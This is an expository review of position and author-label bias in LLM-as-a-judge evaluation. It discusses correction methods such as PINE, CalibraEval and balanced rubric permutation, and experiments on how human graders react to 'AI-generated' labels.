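In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change how the judge model reads the two answers, whereas an order swap leaves the model itself unchanged. Language models use attention, a calculation through which each word incorporates information from other words. In most models attention runs one way, so words in the second answer can incorporate information from the first, but words in the first can't incorporate information from the second. Models also encode how far apart words are, and the most common method tends to give nearby text more weight.

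Their method, PINE, removes both differences without retraining the model:

1. Words in each answer can draw on the whole of the other answer. Within an answer, attention still runs one way, because the model would otherwise lose track of word order.
2. While the model processes an answer, it numbers the positions as if that answer came last.
3. While it processes the text after both answers, including its own verdict, it treats the answer that this text draws on more as the nearer one. It measures this without using position and adjusts for length. In early trials without that adjustment, a length bias replaced the position bias.

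The model does this at every layer, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that its output is then the same whichever answer comes first. The remaining question is how often that output is correct.

The test of PINE used RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Its reasoning section comes closest to having an answer key, because it pairs correct mathematical solutions with flawed ones and working code with buggy code. The table shows accuracy on that section for six of the nine models. The midpoint is the average of the first two columns. It is also the score a model would get from judging each pair in both orders, if a verdict that changed with the order earned half a point.

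| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Midpoint | Reported random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
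| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare PINE with a single random order and report gains of 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases. But that baseline looks too low. Shuffling the answers should give a score near the midpoint between the two fixed orders' scores, yet four of the nine models scored lower with the random order than with either fixed order. Chance is very unlikely to explain the nine-point shortfall for Qwen 1.5 32B. Across all nine models, PINE's average gain is 7.1 points over the reported random order but only about 3.5 over the midpoint. On the full benchmark, the average gain over the midpoint is less than one point.

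Llama 3 8B's verdict had changed with answer order on 27.6% of the reasoning pairs. PINE removed every flip, but the model's accuracy was almost exactly what a plain swap would have given. Other models gained more, and Qwen 1.5 72B did worse than it would have with a plain swap.

The paper also briefly compares PINE with permutation, which averages over the possible orders. On the reasoning section, Llama 3 8B scored 69.0% with permutation and 73.4% with PINE, and Qwen 1.5 7B scored 58.2% and 63.0%. On the full benchmark, PINE led by less than one point for both models.

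PINE takes about twice as long as a single ordinary verdict, so it saves no time over a swap. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's service. It can also disrupt the judge's other behaviour. With PINE, some models answered the user's question instead of comparing the answers, or ignored the required format.

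### CalibraEval: correcting the probabilities

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, correct the judge's output probabilities instead. An ordinary swap changes two things at once, because the answer that moves from first to second place also changes its letter from A to B. CalibraEval separates them with three versions of the prompt and records the probability that the judge names "A" in each:

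| Listed first | Listed second | Probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|
| A: answer X | B: answer Y | $s_0$ |
| B: answer Y | A: answer X | $s_1$ |
| A: answer Y | B: answer X | $s_2$ |

If neither place nor letter affects the judge, $s_0$ equals $s_1$, and $s_0$ and $s_2$ add up to 1. CalibraEval looks for a curve $g$ that turns raw probabilities into corrected ones and comes as close as possible to meeting both conditions. Across all pairs, it minimizes the sum of

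$$[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2+[g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2-\lambda\,[g(s_0)-g(s_2)]^2.$$

Without the last term, a curve that turned every probability into 50% would be a perfect solution. Li, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and require that a higher raw probability never produce a lower corrected one. The method uses only the judge's own disagreements, not an answer key.

Suppose a judge names "A" with 80% probability when X has that letter and with 60% when Y has it. Without correction, the judge picks X in one order and Y in the other. The corrected probabilities should add up to 100%, so the curve might turn 80% into 60% and 60% into 40%, and both verdicts then favour X. This raises the raw probability needed for a verdict of "A" from 50% to about 70%.

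Li, Chen and colleagues tested six judges on all of RewardBench, including the parts without an answer key. In the table, imbalance measures how much a judge's accuracy depends on whether the preferred answer is A or B.

| Judge | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0 | 6.5 | 65.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 6.9 | 65.0% | 67.1% |
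| Qwen 14B | 11.6 | 2.7 | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| ChatGPT | 16.8 | 5.5 | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 72B | 4.0 | 0.9 | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 1.4 | 89.3% | 89.5% |

CalibraEval reduced ChatGPT's imbalance by two thirds and raised its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. GPT-4o had little imbalance to begin with, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The accuracy before correction is an average over prompts with the positions and letters swapped, each scored separately. The gains are therefore measured against single orders, and the study does not compare CalibraEval with a swap that combines both verdicts.

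Such a test would matter because averaging the two orders correctly judges every pair that CalibraEval judges correctly in both orders, and possibly more. If X is correct, averaging the raw probabilities picks it whenever $s_0$ is greater than $s_2$. CalibraEval gets both verdicts right only if its cut-off, which is the same for every pair, also falls between $s_0$ and $s_2$. CalibraEval's advantage is that a judge with a fitted curve needs only one call per pair. Fitting ChatGPT's curve on 10% of the pairs preserved more than 85% of the improvement in consistency.

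### Moving the correct option while removing the evidence

Both corrections raise accuracy by less than one might expect from the fall in bias. There is a likely reason in an experiment from *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025). The experiment used 7,609 questions from SQuAD-it, an Italian set of questions about short passages, and Gemini 2 wrote a plausible wrong answer to each. Five models chose between the correct and wrong answers, once with the correct answer first and once with it second.

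In the easiest version, the models also read the passage containing the answer. In the next, they saw only the question and the two options. In the last, both options were irrelevant and wrong, so the figures measure only how often a model picked one particular wrong option. Each cell gives the result when the correct option (or, in the last version, that wrong option) came first, then the result when it came second.

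| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Both options wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% | 64.8% / 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% | 41.1% / 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% | 61.6% / 26.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% | 25.6% / 52.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% | 70.5% / 28.8% |

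With the passage, moving the correct option changed accuracy by only one or two percentage points for four of the five models. Without it, the gap ranged from 3 to 37 points, and with two wrong options it ranged from 18 to 54 points. Some of this gap is not position bias, because without the passage Llama gave no usable answer to 2,026 questions when the correct option came second, compared with 507 when it came first. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth in bias as exponential, but three conditions with no numerical scale cannot establish that.

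The pattern suggests that position matters most when a model has little other basis for choosing. If so, many flips occur on pairs where the judge can barely distinguish the better answer, and correcting for position leaves only a weak preference to decide them. The direction of the bias can also change. Phi-4 favoured the second option when it had no passage and the first when both options were wrong, so a correction fitted to one kind of question may fail on another.

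Newer models still change some verdicts when the answer order is swapped and they judge quality without an answer key. *mimeo* (2026) tests agent skills compiled from experts' public writing. In two experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders for 54% and 75% of pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 32% and 35%. Some of the changed verdicts may involve ties, which the judges could declare.

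### Errors that no order correction can repair

If a judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders, there is no flip to resolve, and averaging the probabilities still picks the wrong answer. CalibraEval's cut-off can correct at most one of the two verdicts, turning the pair into a flip, because the judge gives "A" a lower probability when the correct answer has that letter than when the wrong one does. PINE produces a new verdict, but nothing in the method favours the correct answer, so it could happen to fix such a pair or could equally spoil one that the judge had got right in both orders.

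Many errors can remain even when answer order plays no part. Tan and colleagues tested five reward models, which score each answer separately, on JudgeBench, and the models picked the wrong answer on 36% to 41% of pairs.

A more likely remedy is a judge that can solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared how well four models answered the JudgeBench questions with how well they judged pairs of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The two scores matched less closely within individual subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the programming questions but judged only 59.5% of those pairs correctly.

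A judge that is robust to answer order can still do poorly on one kind of error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs in which one answer had a known flaw. They counted a judge as robust to order only when it was right in both orders, reasoning that a consistently wrong judge is no more useful than an unstable one. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for robustness to order and the best overall accuracy, 89.7%. But when the flaw was a missing qualification, it picked the better answer only 59.2% of the time, 11.3 points behind the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

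## Order corrections tested against human rankings and scores

When there is no answer key, one common standard is a human gold ranking, an ordering of texts derived from human ratings. JudgeBench gives every pair equal weight, but a ranking combines many comparisons of each text, so a judge can get many pairs wrong and still put the texts in nearly the right order.

### Turning verdicts on pairs into a ranking

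The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, is a standard way to combine pairwise verdicts. It gives each text $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that it beats text $j$ at

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Sorting the texts by strength gives the ranking. Cai and colleagues estimated order effects using this model with an added term for position.

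Brocai and Becker (2026) use the model in *Pair Difficulty Matters* to argue that flips on close pairs do very little harm to a ranking. Their judges see each pair in both orders, and a flip counts as a tie, worth half a win to each text. The table shows how much credit the stronger text loses at three gaps in strength.

| Gap in strength | Wins the model expects for the stronger text | Credit after a flip | Credit lost |
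|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A tie is almost the right result when two texts are nearly equal in strength, but it gives a much stronger text nearly half a win less than it should get.

Brocai and Becker make the argument with probabilities. The log-odds of the expected verdict equal the gap in strength between the two texts. At a gap of 0.1, the expected verdict is 1.1 times as likely as the opposite one, but at a gap of 3 it is 20 times as likely. This ratio measures how surprising a wrong verdict is, not how far it moves a text in the ranking. If every text meets every other text equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order of total wins, and reversing one verdict transfers one win from one text to the other, whatever the gap.

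Errors on pairs far apart in quality do more damage because they all move scores towards the middle of the scale, where random errors can more easily change the texts' order. A strong text will win some close comparisons by luck and lose others, but it should beat much weaker texts almost every time, so errors in those comparisons almost always lower its score.

Brocai and Becker first tested the argument with simulated judges. Every judge picked the same winner as a simulated person in exactly 60% of pairs, but the judges differed in which pairs they disagreed on. Their rankings matched the true order much less closely when more of the disagreements fell on far-apart pairs. This effect shrank when the judges agreed with the person more often, because all of them then came close to a perfect ranking. It also shrank when the judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with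 the person, and guessing may better describe what a judge that flips is doing.

### Six judges and two sets of school texts

The main experiment used texts that people had already rated. CLEAR contains excerpts from school reading, which teachers compared in pairs, choosing the one students would find easier to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains argumentative essays by students, which people scored from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker took 200 texts from each collection and had six small judge models compare pairs of them in both orders. They then compared each judge's ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

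In the table, "consistent" means the judge picked the same text in both orders. Far-apart pairs are roughly the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in human ratings.

| Judge | CLEAR: consistent, all pairs | CLEAR: consistent, far-apart pairs | CLEAR: rank correlation | ASAP: consistent, all pairs | ASAP: consistent, far-apart pairs | ASAP: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
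| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 90% | 0.69 | 79% | 85% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 96% | 0.83 | 73% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 92% | 0.76 | 78% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 97% | 0.79 | 83% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 46% | 0.68 | 34% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 96% | 0.83 | 84% | 95% | 0.74 |

Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the CLEAR pairs, and every flip favoured the text shown first. Its ranking still correlated 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78%. Just over half of Gemma-3-4B's consistent verdicts came from the quarter of pairs whose texts were furthest apart. The flips had little effect on the order because each one gives both texts half a win. The consistent verdicts were enough to separate the easy texts from the hard ones, but could do little to sort the texts in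 the middle.

GPT-5.4-nano's result also shows that a judge can disagree with people consistently. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of the far-apart CLEAR pairs but ranked the texts no better than a judge that flipped on most of them. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) likewise found that four small judges matched JudgeBench's answer key on only 60% to 69% of the pairs that did not flip.

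Comparing the two GPT judges leads to the same conclusion. On CLEAR, they flipped about equally often, but GPT-5.4-mini ranked the texts much better. On ASAP, GPT-5.4-nano was significantly more consistent, but their rankings were equally accurate. The bias varied in direction as well as size. On CLEAR, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips favoured the first text, but on ASAP only 3% did.

The experiment does not show how much swapping the order improved the rankings, because Brocai and Becker did not also rank the texts using only one order of each pair. Showing each pair once in random order would give the same result on average, with more noise. A fixed order would be much riskier, since Gemma-3-4B would have favored whichever texts came first most often.

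### Consistency as a guide to ranking accuracy

Brocai and Becker checked whether more consistent judges also produced more accurate rankings across 12 combinations of six judges and two collections. Consistency on far-apart pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the closest quarter of pairs. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant after a correction for testing several measures.

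With 12 results, though, a real but moderate relationship could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the 0.56 does not show that overall consistency is useless. The results are also not fully independent, because each judge appears twice. A rank correlation of 0.90 describes the order of the judges, not the size of the differences between them. On CLEAR, for example, Gemma-3-4B was about half as consistent as GPT-5.4-nano on far-apart pairs, but its ranking was only 0.015 less accurate.

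There is also a practical difficulty, because identifying which pairs are far apart requires human ratings, and anyone with those ratings could compare the judge's ranking with the human one directly. Overall consistency is attractive mainly because it needs no ratings.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, are much more positive about overall consistency. Across 13 judges, the rank correlation between inconsistency and error rate was 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial questions and 0.89 on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general ability may have raised both consistency and accuracy. Feng, Wang and colleagues also counted errors on single pairs, and these errors can matter even when the final ranking is good. For the LLMBar comparison, they measured inconsistency on answers from six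 models of clearly different ability. Many of the paired answers probably differed widely in quality, so the result may fit Brocai and Becker's better than it first appears.

The same study suggests that human verdicts are also least consistent on close pairs. Feng and colleagues showed each pair in one order to one person and in the opposite order to another. The two verdicts differed on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from the six different models, and on 33.2% when one model had written both. These figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order. A judge that disagrees with one person's verdict on a close pair may therefore be no less reliable than that person.

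The human standard in Brocai and Becker's experiment has weaknesses. Teachers' opinions of which text is easier don't measure what students understand. On ASAP, 28% of pairs had the same whole-number mark, which could hide small differences in quality. Excluding those pairs raised every judge's rank correlation by 0.01 to 0.06 and left the 0.90 unchanged.

All the texts came from education, and the judges were small models. Brocai and Becker chose small judges partly because larger models come close to the best achievable score on these texts. The results may not carry over to a leaderboard of the strongest models, where most systems are close in quality and flips on close pairs could obscure the order that the leaderboard is meant to show.

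### When position bias makes a judge look insensitive

Position bias can also affect how much weight a judge gets when researchers pool several judges' preferences into one ranking. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model include a sensitivity parameter for each judge, which measures how strongly its preferences respond to differences in quality. Researchers can then give sensitive judges more weight or drop insensitive ones.

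Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *OSCAR* that a model that ignores position underestimates the sensitivity of a judge with position bias, even when the data average both answer orders. Let $D$ be how often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus how often it picks the second. For pairs close in quality, the estimated sensitivity is about $1-D^2$ times the true one. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and the estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value.

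On the closest quarter of CLEAR pairs, Gemma-3-4B picked the first text in both orders 91% of the time. If those texts are treated as equally good, $D$ is about 0.91, and the formula gives a rough estimate that the measured sensitivity would be about a sixth of the true one. A researcher who selected judges by sensitivity might drop Gemma-3-4B, although its ranking was about as good as GPT-5.4-nano's.

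Liu and colleagues correct for answer order by estimating each judge's position effect along with its sensitivity. On MT-Bench, a statistical model without position effects ranked Claude-v1 first. Adding them put GPT-4 first, and the new ranking matched the one from human votes. Across four datasets, adding position effects also improved predictions of the judges' verdicts on new data, but that does not show closer agreement with people.

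### Close in quality or close in wording

In the news-summary experiment, Zarei and colleagues compared 3,412 flipped pairs with 6,188 consistent ones and found that the summaries in them were almost equally similar. At first, this seems to contradict the idea that flips occur mostly on close pairs. They measured how closely the embeddings of the two summaries in each pair pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning an exact match. The average was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for consistent ones. A separate measure, which compares the structure of who did what to whom, gave 0.375 and 0.371.

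Neither similarity measure captures quality. Two summaries can share almost every word while one gets a crucial number wrong, and two essays with different arguments can deserve the same mark. The summaries in each pair also described the same article at nearly the same length, which limited how much their similarity could vary. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't tell which summary is better. The similarity scores fit that explanation but can't test it, because nobody rated the summaries.

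Similarity was somewhat related to ties. When three of the judges were allowed to answer "Equal", the pairs they called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs where they named a winner both times. The similarity scores of the two groups still overlapped considerably.

Testing whether swapping the answer order flips more verdicts when the answers are close in quality requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. In their large swap study, Shi and colleagues calculated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted flips as ties. A judge that flipped on every pair would give every system a 50% win rate and a quality gap of zero, so some link between small gaps and frequent flips is built into the measure.

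Human ratings avoid this circularity. Excluding Gemma-3-4B, the judges in Brocai and Becker's study were consistent on 57% to 73% of pairs in the quarter of CLEAR pairs with the closest human ratings, and on 90% to 97% in the quarter with ratings furthest apart. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) reports a weaker link for scientific papers. Verdicts were more consistent when the two papers' review scores were further apart, but the effect was small, though statistically significant. The study deliberately chose papers of clearly different quality, so it may have had too few close pairs to show a stronger effect.

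### Rotating the options in a rubric

Xu and colleagues rotated the scores in a rubric to measure position bias, and the same rotation can correct it. For a five-point rubric, the method, called balanced permutation, uses ten different orders of the scores:

| Ascending rotations | Descending rotations |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
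| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

Across the ten lists, each score appears exactly twice in each position. The judge scores the text once with each list, and the final score is the average of the ten. If a judge sometimes picks the last option regardless of the text, those picks will be spread equally across the scores. They pull the average towards 3, but no longer skew it towards high or low marks.

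Any average of ten scores might agree better with people than a single score does, even if position had no effect. Xu and colleagues therefore compared three ways of spending the same ten readings:

- **Balanced:** the ten orders in the table.
- **Random:** ten orders drawn at random.
- **Fixed:** the normal order from 1 to 5, repeated ten times.

If balanced order beats fixed order, varying the order has helped more than repeating the same reading would. If balanced order also beats random order, balancing the order exactly has helped more than just varying it.

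They tested six open models on two collections with human scores. HANNA provided 96 stories, scored on six qualities such as surprise and empathy, and SummEval provided 400 news summaries, scored on four. The table shows how much higher the correlation with human scores was under balanced orders than under the fixed one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Unevenness is a chi-squared statistic that measures how far the judge's choices departed from an equal split across positions. It can be compared between judges on the same collection but not between collections.

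| Judge | HANNA: unevenness | HANNA: gain in correlation | SummEval: unevenness | SummEval: gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 166 | +0.075* | 640 | +0.083* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | +0.021 | 25 | +0.018* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27 | −0.009 | 266 | +0.050* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | +0.076* | 143 | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 243 | −0.004 | 370 | +0.035* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 395 | +0.070* | 1,692 | +0.027* |

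Balanced orders beat the fixed order in eight of the 12 combinations and were never significantly worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction helps mainly when a judge is strongly biased. This broadly holds for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B, which gained on both collections. But a judge's position bias is only a rough guide to how much closer to human scores the correction will bring it. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest bias on HANNA and gained nothing there, while Qwen3.5-27B had a much weaker bias and gained the most.

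Exactly balancing the orders added very little over randomizing them. Balanced and random orders were statistically indistinguishable in ten of the 12 combinations, and balanced orders did better by only about 0.015 in the other two. Among the judges that benefited from more orders, about two-thirds of the improvement from one order to ten came with the first three, and about 85% with the first five. Three random orders would therefore give most of the benefit of ten with less than a third as many orders to grade.

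### Whether the gain comes from removing bias

Comparing ten repeats of a fixed order with ten balanced orders does not cleanly separate bias removal from averaging. The judges ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output almost every time. The ten repeats therefore produced nearly identical scores, and averaging them gave only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders. Varying the order cancels the position bias, but it also produces more varied scores to average.

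Averaging those different scores could help even without reducing bias. A single reading gives a whole number from 1 to 5, so many texts share the same score. An average of ten varied readings can be 3.4 or 3.7, which allows finer distinctions. Xu and colleagues found this effect in Qwen3.5-9B, where a higher temperature raised the correlation with human scores on HANNA from 0.22 to 0.31 while position bias stayed about the same. Temperature made little difference for the other five judges, so finer scores may not explain their gains. A more direct test would average ten readings that vary something harmless other than the order, such as the wording of the instructions.

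Changing the number of points on the rubric is not a reliable alternative. The position effect was weakest with three or five points for five of the six judges, and it was usually stronger with two or nine points. For Gemma-3-27B, it roughly doubled when the rubric went from five points to nine.

Correcting for the order of the scores also does not remove the effect of the order of the qualities. When one prompt asked for scores on several qualities, their order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality. In the most extreme case, moving one quality of the news summaries between its best and worst positions changed Qwen3.5-9B's average score for it by 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

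Xu and colleagues repeated the equal-cost test, rotating the qualities instead of the scores. Balanced orders beat the fixed order in six of 12 combinations and again differed little from random orders. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Even with balanced orders, average correlations ranged only from 0.26 to 0.51 across judges and collections, so most of the disagreement with people had causes that rotating the list could not remove.

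### Which people set the standard

SummEval has ratings from experts and from crowdworkers hired online for small tasks. Xu and colleagues used the experts' ratings, and the choice can matter a great deal. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) predicted each rater's verdicts on pairs of SummEval summaries from the other human raters' verdicts, with or without GPT-4o-mini as an extra judge. GPT-4o-mini saw each pair in both orders, and the method estimated the model's position effect separately from its preference.

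Adding GPT-4o-mini, corrected for position, raised the accuracy of predictions for experts from 43.7% to 65.3% but lowered it for crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. Part of the reason is that there were five crowdworkers and only three experts, so predictions from people alone followed the crowdworkers' majority. The comparison adds or removes the whole judge, so it does not isolate the effect of the order correction.

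### Changes in the top-ranked answer

Balancing the answer order can change the winner on many prompts while barely changing the correlation with human scores. Switching from a fixed order to balanced orders changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. On SummEval, Qwen3.5-27B ranked four summaries of each article on one quality at a time. Balanced orders barely changed its correlation with human scores but changed the top summary in 26% of these rankings.

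Position bias probably does not explain all of these changes. Under the fixed order, several of the four candidates will often share the highest whole-number score, so the tie-breaking rule determines the winner. Averaging scores over ten orders usually removes these ties. This may help explain why even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average position bias, often changed its top candidate.

Xu and colleagues did not check whether people preferred the new winners. For a system that uses the scores to pick a single answer, a better test of the correction would be how often people prefer the new winner to the answer it replaced.

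## Human graders told who wrote the work

Researchers can test the effect of an author label much as they test answer order, by keeping the texts fixed and changing only what they tell the grader about the author. This is harder with people than with model judges, because someone who has just graded a pair will remember it. Most experiments therefore use different graders for each version, so researchers can measure how far a label shifts the average grade, but not which verdicts it changed.

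### The same texts under true and swapped labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from online workers, who compared pairs of texts. A person wrote one text in each pair, and GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B wrote the other, which was of similar length. Depending on the task, workers chose the more readable introduction to a Wikipedia article, the clearer and more relevant news summary, or the paragraph that better supported an argument. One group saw the texts marked only "1" and "2", another saw correct "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels, and a third saw those labels swapped.

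The workers without labels also had to guess which text a person had written. They were wrong 49.9% of the time on the introductions, 50.1% on the persuasive paragraphs and 43.1% on the summaries. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the workers could not tell the texts apart, but the workers did slightly better than chance on the summaries, and with about 1,800 guesses that is very unlikely to be luck. The AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36, which may have given some workers a clue.

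In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used the same three conditions to study literary style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. Each of 556 people then read five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched a named style, such as "Cockney" or "Dream". The group without labels saw no mention of AI, whereas Zhu and colleagues had made their workers think about authorship before choosing.

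The table shows how often people chose the text that a person had actually written. The last column is the figure for true labels minus the figure for swapped labels.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 |
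| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 |
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 |

Zhu and colleagues report a preference of over 30% for the human label, which is a relative increase over the unlabelled condition. On the introductions, for example, the human text gained 16 percentage points from a baseline of 48.8%, an increase of about a third.

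Swapping the labels is a better test of the label's own effect, because a true label might draw a reader's attention to a real weakness in the AI text. When the human summaries had the AI label, people chose them only about half as often as they did without labels.

A simple model fits most of these figures. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of choices go to whichever text has the human label, and that the rest match the choices people make without labels, when a share $b$ pick the human text. The human text's share is then

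$$\text{true labels} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,b, \qquad \text{swapped labels} = (1-\lambda)\,b.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $\lambda$, so the last column of the table estimates the share of choices that follow the label. For the literary passages, $\lambda$ is 13.7%, and the model implies that 44.6% of people would choose the human passage without labels. The actual figure was 44.7%. The model's estimates are also within three points for the introductions and the persuasive paragraphs, but its estimate for the summaries is 7.5 points too low. Even where the model fits well, we can't tell from the averages whether a third of the workers ignored the texts or every worker gave the label a little weight.

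The wording of the labels may explain part of the effect in Haverals and Martin's experiment. The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some readers may have deferred to a named author and translator rather than to human writers in general. Haverals and Martin tested other wordings only on model judges, whose choices had shifted 2.5 times as far as people's under the original labels.

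Neither experiment had a standard of correctness. Readability and persuasiveness are matters of opinion. Zhu and colleagues inspected some of the AI texts and noticed no invented facts, but they did not check whether workers had chosen the more accurate summary. Haverals and Martin chose style because it has no definitive benchmark, but a few of their styles have checkable rules. A lipogram, for example, must avoid a particular letter. Scoring the pairs in those styles separately would have shown whether the labels led people to choose passages that broke the rules.

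Zhu and colleagues warn that the same bias could enter the human ratings that developers use to train models. This could happen only if raters knew or guessed who wrote each text, which is one reason for voting sites to hide model names.

### True labels on everyday questions

Labels had a much smaller effect when people chose between answers to questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) paired a human answer to each of 25 popular questions with one from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B. Each participant saw up to five pairs. Of the 846 people in the final sample, 401 were shown who had written each answer and 445 were not.

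Without labels, people chose the human answer in 588 of 2,006 comparisons, or 29%. With labels, they chose it in 583 of 1,773, or 33%. They still chose the AI answer two thirds of the time when they knew the source, although the title suggests that people then stop favouring AI answers. On the same simple model, about 5% of choices followed the label, compared with 31% for the Wikipedia introductions, calculated the same way from the unlabelled and correctly labelled groups.

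The AI answers may have been so much more appealing that fewer choices were close enough for the label to change. They were also longer, which alone could have won them some votes. They averaged between 1,854 and 2,265 characters, depending on the model, compared with 1,515 for the human answers. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their participants, questions and labels.

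Even the four-point shift is less certain than the paper suggests. The analysis groups answers by the participant's gender to allow for similarities within each group. That method needs many groups to work well, and here there were only two or three. Grouping by participant would have made more sense, because each person made several choices. The same problem weakens the paper's finding that disclosure affected men but not women.

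Some questions, such as "What was the first cloned animal?" and how to undo a recent change in the programming tool Git, had right answers, while others, such as "What is the purpose of life", did not. Parshakov and colleagues recorded only which answer people preferred. They could have marked the answers to the factual questions for accuracy and checked whether people made better choices with or without labels.

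### When following a label costs accuracy

The effect of labels on accuracy depends on how often the favoured author is right. Suppose each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, as in JudgeBench. People without labels choose correctly in a share $a$ of pairs, and the human answer is the correct one in a share $h$. If true labels lead people to choose the human answer in a share $\lambda$ of cases, regardless of its content, their accuracy becomes

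$$(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,h.$$

The labels help if $h$ is greater than $a$ and do harm if it is smaller. In an invented example, people choose correctly 75% of the time without labels, and 30% of choices follow the label once it appears:

| How often the human answer is correct | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 67.5% |
| 20% | 75% | 58.5% |

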